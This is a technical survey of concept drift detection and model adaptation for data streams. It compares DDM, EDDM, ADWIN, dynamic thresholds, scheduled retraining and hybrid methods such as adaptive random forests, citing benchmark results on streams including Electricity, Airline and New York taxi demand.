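Gradual drift is hard to detect because the error rate may rise so slowly that the running average absorbs much of the rise. There is also no single correct moment for the alarm, and some researchers doubt that the detection task is well defined. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) is a variant of DDM designed for gradual drift. It tracks the number of examples between consecutive errors and adds two standard deviations to the average. EDDM gives a warning when this sum falls below 95% of its highest value so far, and raises an alarm when it falls below 90%. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, EDDM handles gradual drift better than DDM but is sensitive to noise, which makes false alarms more likely.

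Even a perfect measurement of the error rate doesn't always show whether retraining would help. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) proved that retraining helps exactly when the current model's error has risen, if two conditions hold. The lowest error that the chosen kind of model could achieve has to stay the same, and the learner has to get close to it when given enough data.

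If the lowest achievable error changes, the alarm can go off when retraining wouldn't help, or fail to go off when it would. Suppose a model makes 5% errors, the lowest rate possible, and then the staff who label the payments start to get 10% of them wrong at random. The measured error rises to 14% and the detector fires, but no new model could do better. Now suppose the staff had always mislabelled 10% of payments, so a perfect model had a measured error of 10%. If they stop making mistakes just as fraudsters change their methods, and the model is now wrong about 10% of payments, the measured error stays the same. No alarm goes off, although a new model could get every payment right.

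### Detectors that need no labels

DDM requires a label for each prediction it checks, to show whether the prediction was correct. An engineer who can label only a random tenth of the stream can still use DDM, but will then need about 490 examples from the stream to get the 49 labelled ones in the first case above.

Some detectors avoid the problem by testing only whether the latest inputs come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so they can raise an alarm before any labels arrive. But because they monitor only p(X), they could not detect the property reader's switch from houses to holiday homes, however much data they had.

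Pham and colleagues note that many such methods rely on the inputs and the labelling rule changing together, which isn't guaranteed. They can also raise false alarms, since a change in the inputs need not make the model worse. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* lists false alarms among the weaknesses of these detectors, along with heavy computation and the large amount of data they may need.

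A compromise is to label a few well-chosen examples. Pham and colleagues found that the best existing method of this kind could demand labels for anything up to the whole stream, and it worked only with its own type of classifier. Their alternative, CDSeer, trains a second model, the "inspector", and works as follows:

1. A program groups the latest inputs into clusters of similar examples.
2. Experts label a sample from the clusters, at most about 1% of the examples.
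3. The program spreads these labels to similar examples and trains the inspector on the result.
4. An ordinary detector such as DDM monitors how often the inspector and the deployed model disagree.

On Ericsson's data, CDSeer's precision, the share of its alarms that were genuine, was 57.1% higher than the earlier method's, and it used 99% fewer labels. The deployed model stays fixed until an alarm fires, but CDSeer's inspector model needs regular retraining, so alarms save less work than they were supposed to. CDSeer also spreads labels to similar inputs on the assumption that they belong to the same class, which is least certain near the boundary between classes.

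### Which examples the new model should learn from

When an alarm fires, someone has to choose the training data for the new model. Baier, Reimold and Kühl distinguish three options. "Last" uses the latest examples before the alarm, "next" waits for a batch of examples after it, and "mixed" takes some from each side. They tried all three on a German company's purchase orders, where handling drift raised accuracy from 54% to 70%.

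The DDM example illustrates what is at stake. The error rate jumps to 50% after example 1,000, and the alarm comes at example 1,049. Suppose the new model needs 100 training examples:

| Choice | Training examples | From the old concept | Extra predictions by the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 950–1,049 | 51 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1,000–1,099 | 1 | 50 |
| Next | 1,050–1,149 | 0 | 100 |

Retraining on the last examples before the alarm ("last") gives a new model at once, but half of its training data is out of date. Waiting for the next 100 examples ("next") ensures that all the data is current, but the old model has to make another 100 predictions in the meantime and gets about 50 of them wrong. Label delay would add to the wait.

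For the smaller rise to 15%, the alarm comes 699 examples after the change. The latest 100 examples therefore all come from the new concept, and "last" has no disadvantage. Training on the examples before the alarm is safer with a slow detector than with a fast one.

DDM's warning level can automatically set where the new model's training data starts. When the error rate reaches the warning level, the program starts storing examples. If the alarm follows, it trains the new model on all the examples from the warning to the alarm. If the error rate falls back, Gama, Medas and colleagues treat the warning as false and leave the model alone.

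After the rise to 15%, this buffer would contain 445 examples, all from the new concept. After the jump to 50%, it would contain only 26, because the alarm follows the warning so quickly that the worst drifts leave the new model with the least data. Twenty-six examples might be enough to learn a rule with two features, but certainly not for the Android apps, which have 4,561 features. If the warning and the alarm coincide, the Menelaus code goes back 300 examples before the alarm, and most of these may belong to the old concept.

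Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues proved that when only the inputs have changed, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods can keep their old examples, because they are flexible enough to fit the old and new regions together. Linear models may have to drop them. Suppose an example is positive when its two features have the same sign. If the first feature is always negative at the start, a linear model learns that a negative second feature means positive. If the first feature later becomes positive, the model has to learn the reverse, even though the true rule hasn't changed. A small tree can fit the data from both periods, which no single straight line can do.

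Their experiments with eight learners on eleven datasets broadly supported this. When the relationship between inputs and labels had changed, models trained on data from both periods did worse than models trained on the new period alone. When only the inputs had changed, the difference was mostly inconclusive. Decision trees and nearest neighbours benefited most from the combined data, while naive Bayes, the perceptron and a linear support vector machine did not benefit. An error-based detector cannot distinguish these two situations, because the error rate can rise in both.

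### Why no fixed threshold is always best

DDM's multiples of s_min, Page-Hinkley's λ and ADWIN's δ all set how much evidence an alarm requires. In November 2025, Lu, Lu and colleagues proved in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that no single fixed threshold is best for every stream, model and adaptation method.

The proof compares two streams that are identical up to and including the first example of a new concept. The new concept stays in the first stream, so reacting immediately helps, but it disappears after that one example in the second. A threshold low enough to fire immediately in the first stream would also fire in the second, where the program would discard a good model, begin to learn the new concept and then have to start again. With a higher threshold, the program would have made only one mistake in the second stream.

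They also proved that a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not give the best accuracy. At the moment of the change, hardly any examples of the new concept exist, so a model trained a little later can be accurate enough to make up for the old model's extra errors during the wait. Waiting might have improved accuracy in the case above, where the buffer held 26 examples.

Their third theorem concerns thresholds that change over time. If a stream is cut into segments with one drift each, using the best threshold for each segment gives accuracy at least as high as any fixed threshold, and higher if the segments need different ones. The "at least as high" part follows directly, because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. The argument for a strict improvement relies on the segments being separate, but in practice an alarm in one segment affects the model that enters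 the next. The best thresholds are also known only in hindsight, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to find them.

For that, they propose an algorithm called Dynamic Threshold Determination. It processes the stream in chunks. When the detector's statistic crosses the threshold, three candidate models run side by side for the next few chunks, three by default:

| Candidate | Assumption | New threshold if it wins |
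|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the previous chunk | The alarm came too late | The statistic's value one chunk earlier, so the detector becomes more sensitive |
| Adapted to the current chunk | The alarm was on time | Unchanged |
| Not adapted | The alarm was false | Slightly above the current value, so the detector becomes less sensitive |

During the comparison, the candidate that did best on the latest chunk makes the predictions. The candidate that does best overall then becomes the new model. The comparison can triple the computation while it lasts, but in tests, varying its length from one to ten chunks made little difference to accuracy.

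Lu, Lu and colleagues tested the algorithm with several detectors and classifiers. In one setting, which they call "sporadic", the classifier learned only after an alarm. These are the average accuracies of naive Bayes in that setting, with DDM and a refined version of the Page-Hinkley test:

| Stream | DDM, fixed | DDM, dynamic | Page-Hinkley, fixed | Page-Hinkley, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
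| Airline (flight delays) | 52.4% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| Electricity | 67.6% | 66.4% | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Power supply | 67.5% | 70.7% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| SEA (artificial, without noise) | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Sine (artificial) | 81.1% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

The dynamic threshold usually helped, by up to about three percentage points here, but it made DDM worse on two of the three real streams. On Airline, it lowered the accuracy of naive Bayes in four of the eight detector configurations. Lu, Lu and colleagues attribute such cases to candidates that do well by chance in the short comparison and push the threshold in the wrong direction.

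Their most striking example is also from Airline. With a fixed threshold, the HDDM-W detector raised 36 alarms in 58 chunks, and naive Bayes was 48.6% accurate. With the dynamic threshold, the detector raised only three alarms, and accuracy rose to 58.3%. But in that run the classifier also learned from every chunk between alarms. When it learned only after an alarm, the dynamic threshold raised accuracy from 48.6% to just 49.9%.

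## The case for retraining on a schedule and ignoring alarms

Some researchers think that incremental updating and drift detectors are both overrated. In their view, an engineer can do at least as well by often refitting a strong ordinary learner on stored data, whether or not the concept has changed.

A schedule needs no alarm threshold and can't miss a drift. If it is frequent enough, it also reacts sooner than a detector, which has to wait for errors to accumulate. In the earlier DDM example, the alarm came 49 examples after the large change and 699 after the small one. A program that refits the model every 50 examples on the latest 50 would have a model trained only on the new concept within 100 examples of either change. But 50 examples may be too few to learn from, and most of the refits will happen when nothing has changed.

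### Why alarms are hard to interpret and to check

In *The Window Dilemma* (February 2026), Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Most detectors compare an older part of a window with a newer part, so the result depends on where the program cuts the window.

Their example is a stream of single numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean starts at 0 and rises by 1 every 10 steps, so it reaches 10 at step 100. The aim is to compare the distribution at the start with the one at the end. These are the means that different cuts would produce on average, with standard deviations in brackets:

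| Cut | Older part | Newer part |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 0 (1.0) | 5 (2.8) |
| After 50 steps | 2 (1.7) | 7 (1.7) |
| After 90 steps | 4 (2.8) | 9 (1.0) |
| True start and end | 0 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |

If the cut is near one end, the mean on that side represents its end well, but the mean on the other side represents its end poorly. If the cut is in the middle, which is common in practice, both means represent their ends poorly. Wherever the cut falls, the two means differ by 5, half the true change.

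A difference of 5 is still easy to detect here, and Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a detector might raise an alarm. Choosing what data to retrain on after the alarm is harder. An engineer who refits a model on the newer half would train it on data with a mean of 7, when the current mean is 10. Scheduled retraining has the same problem, because someone still has to choose the training window. This part of the argument weakens the case for detectors but doesn't strengthen the case for schedules.

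Their second objection is that researchers usually can't verify an alarm. Real streams rarely come with a record of when the concept changed, so researchers often attach a detector to a classifier and check whether accuracy rises. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that inferring real drift from a rise in accuracy is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because detecting real drift may raise accuracy but so can other things. For example, accuracy can rise simply because the detector makes the model reset more often.

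Researchers can verify alarms when they know where the drifts are. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 streams with annotated drift points, including the INSECTS streams of real measurements. They also showed that a detector's results can depend heavily on the classifier it monitors. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, DDM missed 40% of the drifts with a Hoeffding tree, 70% with naive Bayes, and 80% with a tree that replaces its own outdated branches.

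### Resets without any detection

Bifet (2017) showed in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* that a drift detector can appear to work without detecting anything. Bifet built a fake detector that signalled a change every 60 examples, whatever the data, and a new model replaced the old one at each signal.

Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2021) reprint the results in *Burst detection-based selective classifier resetting*. With naive Bayes on the Electricity data, the fake detector gave 86.16% accuracy, against 84.83% for EDDM and 81.18% for DDM. It also gave the highest accuracy on CoverType, and on both datasets with a Hoeffding tree, though by less than one percentage point each time.

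Bifet attributes this to the runs of equal labels described earlier, which let a newly reset model score well just by favouring the latest class. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) gives the same explanation for its finding that detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy.

The extreme version of this strategy uses no model and repeats the last label. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, collected the published results of 16 stream classifiers on the Electricity dataset. Ten of them scored below 85.3%, the accuracy achieved by repeating the last label.

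They also worked out that this baseline, which repeats the last label, beats always predicting the more common of two classes if runs of the rare label are longer than two examples on average. Always predicting the common class causes one mistake per rare example, while repeating the last label causes two per run of rare examples, one when the run starts and one just after it ends. Runs average more than two examples if a rare label is followed by another more than half the time. On Electricity, a rare label is followed by another 83% of the time, and repeating the last label is right 85% of the time, against 58% for always predicting the common class. In a stream of ozone readings, a rare label is followed by another only 11% of the time, and always predicting the common class is right 97% of the time, against 94% for repeating the last label.

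A classifier can gain accuracy from runs of identical labels, but only if each label arrives before the next prediction. De Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, show how unrealistic this can be with PKLot, where the task is to tell whether a parking space is occupied. Repeating the last label is right 99.96% of the time, but nobody running such a system would learn the true state of one space before classifying the next. Where labels do arrive in time, an engineer can add the previous label to the inputs, as Bifet and colleagues propose, and an ordinary classifier can use it without constant resets.

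De Almeida and colleagues also tested alarms that went off at random. They reset a Hoeffding tree with a fixed probability after each example and compared it with a tree that used DDM:

| Stream | No alarms | Random alarms | DDM | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAGGER (artificial, abrupt drift) | 86.2% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 62.0% |
| Hyperplane (artificial, gradual drift) | 87.1% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 49.9% |
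| Electricity | 79.2% | 83.2% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| CoverType | 80.3% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 95.1% |
| Airlines | 65.1% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 58.1% |
| Poker hands | 76.1% | 78.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |

On the two artificial streams, which definitely contain drift, DDM beat random alarms by almost five percentage points. On the other four, it led by about two points at most and clearly lost on poker hands. The comparison somewhat favours random alarms, because de Almeida and colleagues picked the best alarm probability for each stream in hindsight, which was zero for Hyperplane and Airlines.

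They suspect that the popular real-world streams contain only minor changes, if any. If so, the results are evidence against using these streams as benchmarks rather than against DDM, which did well where the drift was substantial.

Frequent alarms can also accompany higher accuracy when the drifts are known. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, rebuilt classifiers after random alarms on artificial streams. Accuracy was high mainly when the alarms missed few drifts, but it also tended to be higher when there were more false alarms. A false alarm did little harm in this experiment because the classifiers started with only 200 training examples. Discarding a model trained on a million examples would do more harm.

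### Ordinary forests against streaming methods

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared 22 methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples each. They paired naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree with DDM, ADWIN and three detectors that need no labels, and reset the model at each alarm. They also reset both learners on a fixed schedule, usually every 60 examples. Between resets, these models kept learning from each example.

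The ordinary learner was a random forest, a group of decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data and vote on the class. One version was refitted on the latest batch only, and another on all the data so far. Both stayed fixed between refits. The comparison also included two online forests, which update with each new example. The adaptive random forest replaces trees based on signals from its detectors, while the aggregated Mondrian forest has no detector.

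These are the accuracies on four of the streams, with each method's median rank over all 11, where 1 is best:

| Method | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Weather | Rialto (10 classes) | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Naive Bayes, DDM | 82.4% | 61.2% | 71.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| Naive Bayes, scheduled resets | 86.3% | 54.2% | 73.2% | 34.9% | 12 |
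| Hoeffding tree, DDM | 86.1% | 60.5% | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9 |
| Hoeffding tree, scheduled resets | 86.0% | 40.0% | 72.6% | 53.9% | 13 |
| Random forest, latest batch | 81.9% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, all data | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 3 |
| Aggregated Mondrian forest | 85.0% | 67.2% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 3 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 71.4% | 78.1% | 72.8% | 2 |

The refitted forests had median ranks of 3 and 4, far better than the median rank of 9 for the best pairing of a detector with naive Bayes or a single Hoeffding tree. Retraining also mattered, since a random forest that learned from the first 100 examples and then never changed had a median rank of only 14. Scoring by Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy did not change the ranks of any of the four adapting forests.

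But the refitted forests differ from the detector pairings in both the learner and the trigger. No random forest in this experiment was refitted after an alarm, so most of the gap may be due to forests being stronger than naive Bayes. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it accounts for drift.

Scheduled resets beat DDM on nine of the 11 streams when both used naive Bayes, but on only four when both used a Hoeffding tree. A Hoeffding tree reset every 60 examples may never grow beyond a single leaf because of its grace period. On the Luxembourg stream, resetting the tree every 32 examples cut its accuracy from 90.2% to 64.0%.

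Both learners also did much worse with scheduled resets on the two insect streams, where the drift is known. On the stream with incremental drift, naive Bayes was 52.6% accurate with ADWIN, 46.5% when it was never reset, and 39.2% with scheduled resets. These streams have few runs of equal labels for a young model to exploit, which fits Bifet's explanation. That explanation doesn't fit Rialto, where scheduled resets raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 18.8% to 34.9% even though successive labels are practically never the same. Dropping old data must have helped there in some other way.

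### When the online forests had to wait

The adaptive random forest had the best median rank, which seems to contradict the claim that ordinary learners are enough. But it could learn from each label as soon as it arrived, while the refitted forests had to wait for the next batch. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore reran both online forests, updating them only as often as the batch forests.

In the rerun, the adaptive random forest's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.7% on CoverType, from 87.4% to 77.0% on Keystroke, from 72.8% to 63.3% on Rialto and from 88.3% to 81.1% on Electricity. It lost less than five percentage points on each of the other streams. On all 11 streams, one of the two refitted forests was the most accurate of the four classifiers, compared with four streams before the rerun.

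Choosing the better of two forests for each stream requires hindsight, though. The forest refitted on all data beat the slowed-down adaptive forest on eight streams, and the forest refitted on the latest batch beat it on seven. The rerun also removes the main advantage of an online learner. That is fair if labels arrive in batches anyway, as they might from a weekly review of suspicious payments, but the first set of results is more relevant if each label arrives promptly.

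Default settings may also have favoured the batch forests. Gower-Winter and colleagues didn't tune any method to the individual streams, which avoids having one method tuned more carefully than another. But the library they used for the batch forests grows 100 trees by default, while the one for the online forests grows 10. More trees usually make a forest's vote more stable, so part of the difference could come from the size of the forests.

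A further test excluded the period before the batch forests had any training data. The forest refitted on all data then rose to a median rank of 1. The other methods' scores still included their first, untrained predictions, so this result is weak evidence about which method is best.

### How often, and on which data

Engineers who retrain on a schedule still have to decide how much old data to keep. Refitting on all the data was more accurate than refitting on only the latest batch for eight of the 11 streams, by as much as 16 percentage points on Yoga. Using only the latest batch was better for the other three, Electricity and both insect streams. This suggests that old examples can stay useful for a long time, but we would see the same result if many of these streams hardly drifted.

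The other decision is how often to retrain. In this experiment, Gower-Winter and colleagues refitted the forests every 50 examples on eight streams, every 500 on the two insect streams and every 5,000 on CoverType, intervals they chose for computational efficiency. A bank that handles thousands of payments an hour would receive 50 examples within minutes, so the results don't show that a monthly schedule would be enough. The experiment is closer to a test of learning from every batch, but with a full refit instead of an incremental update.

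Refitting this often takes a lot of computation if the program keeps all the data. Rialto has 82,250 examples, so refitting every 50 examples means training about 1,600 forests, the last of them on nearly the whole stream. The training sets would contain about 68 million examples in total, more than 800 times the length of the stream.

When scheduled retrainings are further apart, alarms can become competitive again. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of capacity forecasting rather than classification, compared monthly retraining with retraining after alarms. Alarms halved the number of retrainings and gave a lower error on half of the time series. *When to Retrain* (2026) found schedules more accurate under abrupt and gradual drift, but not under recurring drift.

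Whether alarms save work also depends on how often they are false. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) warns that detectors based on error rates often raise many false alarms, and retraining after each one wastes effort. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025), two oversensitive detectors led to higher energy use than periodic retraining on a Google dataset, and one also made the predictions slightly worse. Yet on each of the study's three datasets, at least one detector saved training energy without making the predictions worse.

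## The case for doing both: updating between alarms and rebuilding when updates no longer suffice

Many researchers see no need to choose between updating and retraining, because the two correct different errors. Small updates may correct a drift too slight to raise an alarm, such as the earlier rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%. A rebuild removes old information that updates are slow to remove, such as the old counts in naive Bayes or the old splits in a Hoeffding tree.

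Some papers call constant updating "passive" and adaptation after a detected change "active". *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) calls methods that combine the two "hybrid". Hybrids differ in how much of the model they replace and in how they choose between an update and a rebuild.

### Resetting a model that also updates

The simplest hybrid attaches a detector to a model that already learns from every example:

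1. The model predicts a label, and the detector records whether the prediction was right.
2. The model learns from the example.
3. If the detector gives a warning, the program starts to train a second model on the new examples. The first model still makes the predictions.
4. If an alarm follows, the second model takes over. If the error rate falls back, the program discards the second model.

Simpler versions skip the warning and start over with an empty model when the alarm goes off, as in the experiments with naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees in *The Window Dilemma*. In their study of purchase orders, Baier and colleagues also combined small updates with retraining after an alarm.

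One difficulty is that the detector needs errors to accumulate, but the updates remove them. *When to Retrain* measured this effect with a linear classifier that learned from every example by gradient descent. On artificial streams with an abrupt drift, ADWIN triggered only 1.1 retrainings per run on average, although the program had the resources for 5 to 20.

The retrainings also brought no benefit. The study compared retraining on a schedule, when the error reached a threshold, after an ADWIN alarm, or not at all, on one artificial and two real datasets. As long as the classifier kept updating, none of the 54 comparisons showed a difference large enough to matter in practice. On a loan dataset, accuracy after the drift was 71.5% with updates alone and 70.2% with updates and scheduled retraining. Each retraining replaced what the model had learned with a fit to a small buffer of recent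 loans.

This is strong evidence against hybrids for linear classifiers whose labels arrive promptly. But small updates can take a linear model from any set of weights to any other, so a new linear model can't learn any rule that the old one couldn't reach. A new tree can, if the old tree's splits are fixed.

Gradient descent can fail in other ways. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) compared updates alone with retraining on a suitable amount of data after each drift. On one dataset, Dysts, the error was 0.432 with retraining and 71.75 with updates alone. Such a large gap suggests that the updates had probably become unstable. On a dataset about cars, updates alone did slightly better.

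### Replacing one branch of a tree

A rebuild can keep the parts of the model that are still accurate. If fraudsters change how they use stolen cards but not how they make bank transfers, the rebuild can keep a decision tree's branch for transfers.

Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, presented the Hoeffding adaptive tree, which can replace a single branch:

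1. Each new example passes from the root to a leaf and updates the statistics at every node on its way.
2. Detectors at the nodes, usually ADWIN, monitor these statistics for changes.
3. When a detector fires, the program starts an alternative subtree at that node and trains it on new examples only. The old subtree still makes the predictions.
4. If the alternative becomes more accurate, it replaces the old subtree.

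A false alarm therefore uses extra computation but should rarely reduce accuracy, because the alternative is adopted only once it has proved more accurate. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved that, after an abrupt change followed by a long enough stable period, the error rate approaches that of a Hoeffding tree grown only on the new concept.

The system that Hulten, Spencer and Domingos built in 2001 also grew alternative subtrees, but on a fixed timetable. By default, it looked for outdated splits every 10,000 examples, trained an alternative on the next 9,000 and tested it on another 1,000. The adaptive tree needs no such guess about the speed of drift. Bifet and Gavaldà compared the two on an artificial stream in which the two classes swapped places at regular intervals. These were the error rates:

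| Examples between swaps | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, best window for each column | 49.9% | 39.5% | 28.6% |
| Adaptive tree | 41.3% | 30.4% | 21.4% |
| Adaptive tree with naive Bayes at the leaves | 35.4% | 24.5% | 13.9% |

On SEA, an artificial stream with smaller changes, the adaptive tree was only slightly better than the older system with its best window and took about four times as long to run.

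Later results are mixed. *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees* (2020) found that the adaptive tree had the lowest error of any single online tree on its drift tests, but the paper traced part of this success to software features missing from the published algorithm. In *The Window Dilemma*, replacing branches did not consistently beat resetting the whole tree.

### Replacing one tree in a forest

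In an ensemble, the program can replace one member while the others continue to vote. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) describes an early version, ADWIN bagging, in which each member has a detector and an alarm from any of them resets the least accurate member. The new member starts with no training, so its vote adds little at first.

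The adaptive random forest gives the replacement a head start:

1. For each new example, the program draws a random number for every tree, six on average, and the tree learns from that many copies of the example. Each split also considers only a random subset of the features. Both steps keep the trees different from one another.
2. Two detectors monitor each tree's errors, one more sensitive than the other.
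3. When the sensitive detector fires, the program starts to grow a new tree in the background, which doesn't vote yet.
4. When the stricter detector fires, the background tree replaces the old one.
5. The trees vote, and more accurate trees have more weight.

The forest's designers tested which of these parts mattered, using 100 trees on 15 streams. The full version averaged 85.2% accuracy, and a version with no detectors and equal votes averaged 79.4%. Equal votes alone made almost no difference, so the loss came from keeping outdated trees. The head start also made no difference on average. Accuracy was 85.3% when an alarm replaced a tree with an empty one, because a few untrained trees among 100 do little harm.

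In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) found that replacing trees contributed much less. They abruptly shifted the boundary between two classes and replayed the same stream with parts of the forest's adaptation switched off. Ordinary updates at the leaves removed 98.6% of the extra errors, while the first tree replacement removed 0.71% and later replacements removed 0.56%.

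The two results are compatible. Minato and colleagues switched on the updates first, so the replacements could reduce only the errors that remained. The drift they tested also moved a straight boundary once and then stopped. In the designers' tests, removing the detectors caused the largest loss, from 72.4% to 47.0%, on a stream in which 50 clusters of examples moved quickly and continuously. Replacing trees seems to matter most when the old splits have little to do with the new concept.

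Minato and colleagues are mainly concerned with a detector outside the forest, meant to alert staff. A bank, for example, may want to know that fraud has changed even if its classifier has already adapted. They used a relative of the Page-Hinkley test with a fixed baseline instead of a running average. After a drift, the test's sum grows by about Δe − δ per example, where Δe is the rise in the error rate and δ is again the tolerance. If Δe is 0.40 and δ is 0.01, the sum reaches a threshold of 50 after about 128 examples. If the forest recovers after 60 examples, the sum peaks at about 23 and the detector raises no alarm.

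Large drifts can be harder to notice than moderate ones because the forest reacts to them faster. With a threshold of 25, the detector missed 8% of drifts that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50. With a threshold of 8, it caught most drifts but raised many false alarms when the data was noisy. ADWIN did better as the outside detector, missing fewer than 5% of the strong drifts when it checked for drift as often as the forest's own detectors did.

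### The switching scheme

The adaptive tree and forest are particular learners. The switching scheme that Baier and colleagues proposed in 2020 works with any learner that allows both updates and retraining. It reacts to each alarm according to the age of the model:

1. If the last full training was less than a year ago, the program updates the existing model.
2. If it was longer ago, the program trains a new model on the latest two years of data, and the year starts again.

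Suppose a model was built at the end of 2010. An alarm in July 2011 triggers an update. An alarm in February 2012 triggers a new model, and any further alarms before February 2013 trigger only updates. The idea is that an updated model benefits from having seen more data than a new one, until the concept has moved too far from the original.

Baier and colleagues first tested the scheme on the demand for yellow taxis in New York. The task was to predict the number of pick-ups in the coming hour in each of the 20 busiest zones, which is regression rather than classification. They trained XGBoost on data from 2009 and 2010 and tested it from 2011 to June 2018. Their main measure was sMAPE, a percentage error relative to the level of demand. A static model had an error of 11.354. These were the errors with four detectors:

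| Detector | Retraining | Updating | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 11.036 | 10.946 | 10.726 |
| STEPD (recent against overall accuracy) | 11.011 | 10.921 | 10.864 |
| Mann-Kendall (steady trends in demand) | 11.023 | 10.914 | 10.816 |
| HDDDM (distribution of demand) | 11.017 | 10.955 | 10.947 |

Switching had the lowest error with every detector, and updating came second, but the differences were small. With ADWIN, switching cut the static model's error by 5.5%, updating by 3.6% and retraining by 2.8%.

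Part of switching's lead over updating with ADWIN may come from differences in the alarms. ADWIN monitored each model's own errors, so the three strategies received different alarms: 36 for retraining, 28 for updating and 33 for switching. Mann-Kendall and HDDDM monitored demand instead, so every strategy received the same alarms. Switching beat updating by 0.220 points with ADWIN, compared with 0.098 with Mann-Kendall and 0.008 with HDDDM.

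The ranking of the two strategies also depends on the error measure. By root mean squared error, which weights large errors most heavily, updating beat switching whichever of the four detectors was used. Baier and colleagues prefer sMAPE because demand for yellow taxis fell from 2014, which makes absolute errors smaller even if the model gets no better. Since busy hours dominate the squared error, switching probably helped most in quieter periods.

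### What the taxi data suggest about endless updating

Baier and colleagues also updated one model every quarter without ever retraining it. This model was the most accurate in the first years, but it got much worse after 2014 and became the least accurate of the leading adaptive strategies they tracked year by year. From 2016, even quarterly retraining was more accurate. The switching scheme's accuracy declined much less.

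They suspect that XGBoost can't benefit from updates forever and eventually needs to be rebuilt. This would fit how its later trees depend on earlier ones. But the decline also began when demand for yellow taxis started to fall, as passengers moved to services such as Uber. The model may have failed because it was old, or because this drift was harder to follow than the earlier ones. Starting a second updating model in 2014 would help separate the two explanations.

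The average error over the whole period doesn't show this reversal. Quarterly updating had an overall error of 10.913, better than the 10.996 of quarterly retraining, because its early lead outweighed its later losses. An engineer who stopped the test in 2014 would have seen no reason to plan a rebuild.

### The flight data, and what two datasets can't show

The second test was a classification task: predicting whether a flight from Chicago's O'Hare airport would be delayed. The data covered about 5.7 million flights from 1990 to 2008, and the first two years served as training data. The static model was 72.09% accurate. The others did better:

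| Detector | Retraining | Updating | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 74.98% | 74.26% | 74.89% |
| HDDDM | 74.30% | 73.73% | 74.94% |

Updating had beaten retraining with all four detectors on the taxi data, but now it was the weakest of the three strategies with both detectors. Switching came first or a close second in all six comparisons, so it is a reasonable choice when you don't know which of the two simpler strategies will suit the data.

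But Baier and colleagues acknowledge that two datasets can't establish a general rule. They designed the scheme for slow, incremental drift and expect sudden or recurring drift to need a different approach. They also assumed that true labels arrive soon after each prediction. The one-year limit suits data with a yearly pattern. For other data, they suggest choosing the limit from knowledge of the application or by a search on validation data.

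Baier and colleagues also didn't test a strategy that both updates and retrains on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell from their results whether the alarms contributed anything beyond the mix of updates and rebuilds. On the taxi data, the ADWIN version of the scheme retrained six times in seven and a half years, or once every 15 months on average. A program that updated every quarter and retrained every year would have made a similar mix of changes without a detector.

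### Hybrids from 2025 and 2026

Xiang, Gong and Chen (2025), in *Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning*, tested a hybrid, DHDA, that also retrains on a schedule between alarms. Their task, also regression, was to predict how well programs such as databases and web servers perform under different settings. DHDA divides the settings into regions, each with its own model. When ADWIN detects a change in one region, DHDA retrains only that region's model. When the data as a whole change enough to call for different regions, it redraws them and retrains every model. Without an alarm, it updates a model on each new batch, except every third time, when it retrains the model in full.

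DHDA had the lowest median error on six of eight systems. Xiang and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time. Without any updates or retraining between alarms, the error rose on all eight systems, including from 11% to 83% on the web server NGINX. Removing the alarms for single regions raised the error on six systems, while removing the alarms for the whole model changed little.

This supports maintaining a model between alarms, but it doesn't show that updates beat frequent retraining. Retraining on every batch was about as accurate as retraining on every third batch, so the updates mainly saved time. Accuracy fell when full retraining was less frequent than that. The streams were also artificial mixtures, in random order, of measurements taken under different conditions, so they may not resemble the drift in a running system.

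Other recent designs also try to limit how much they rebuild. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) attached a detector to each cluster of similar examples and adapted only the affected part of the model. In its tests, this strategy best balanced accuracy, number of updates and computation, although no strategy was best on all three.

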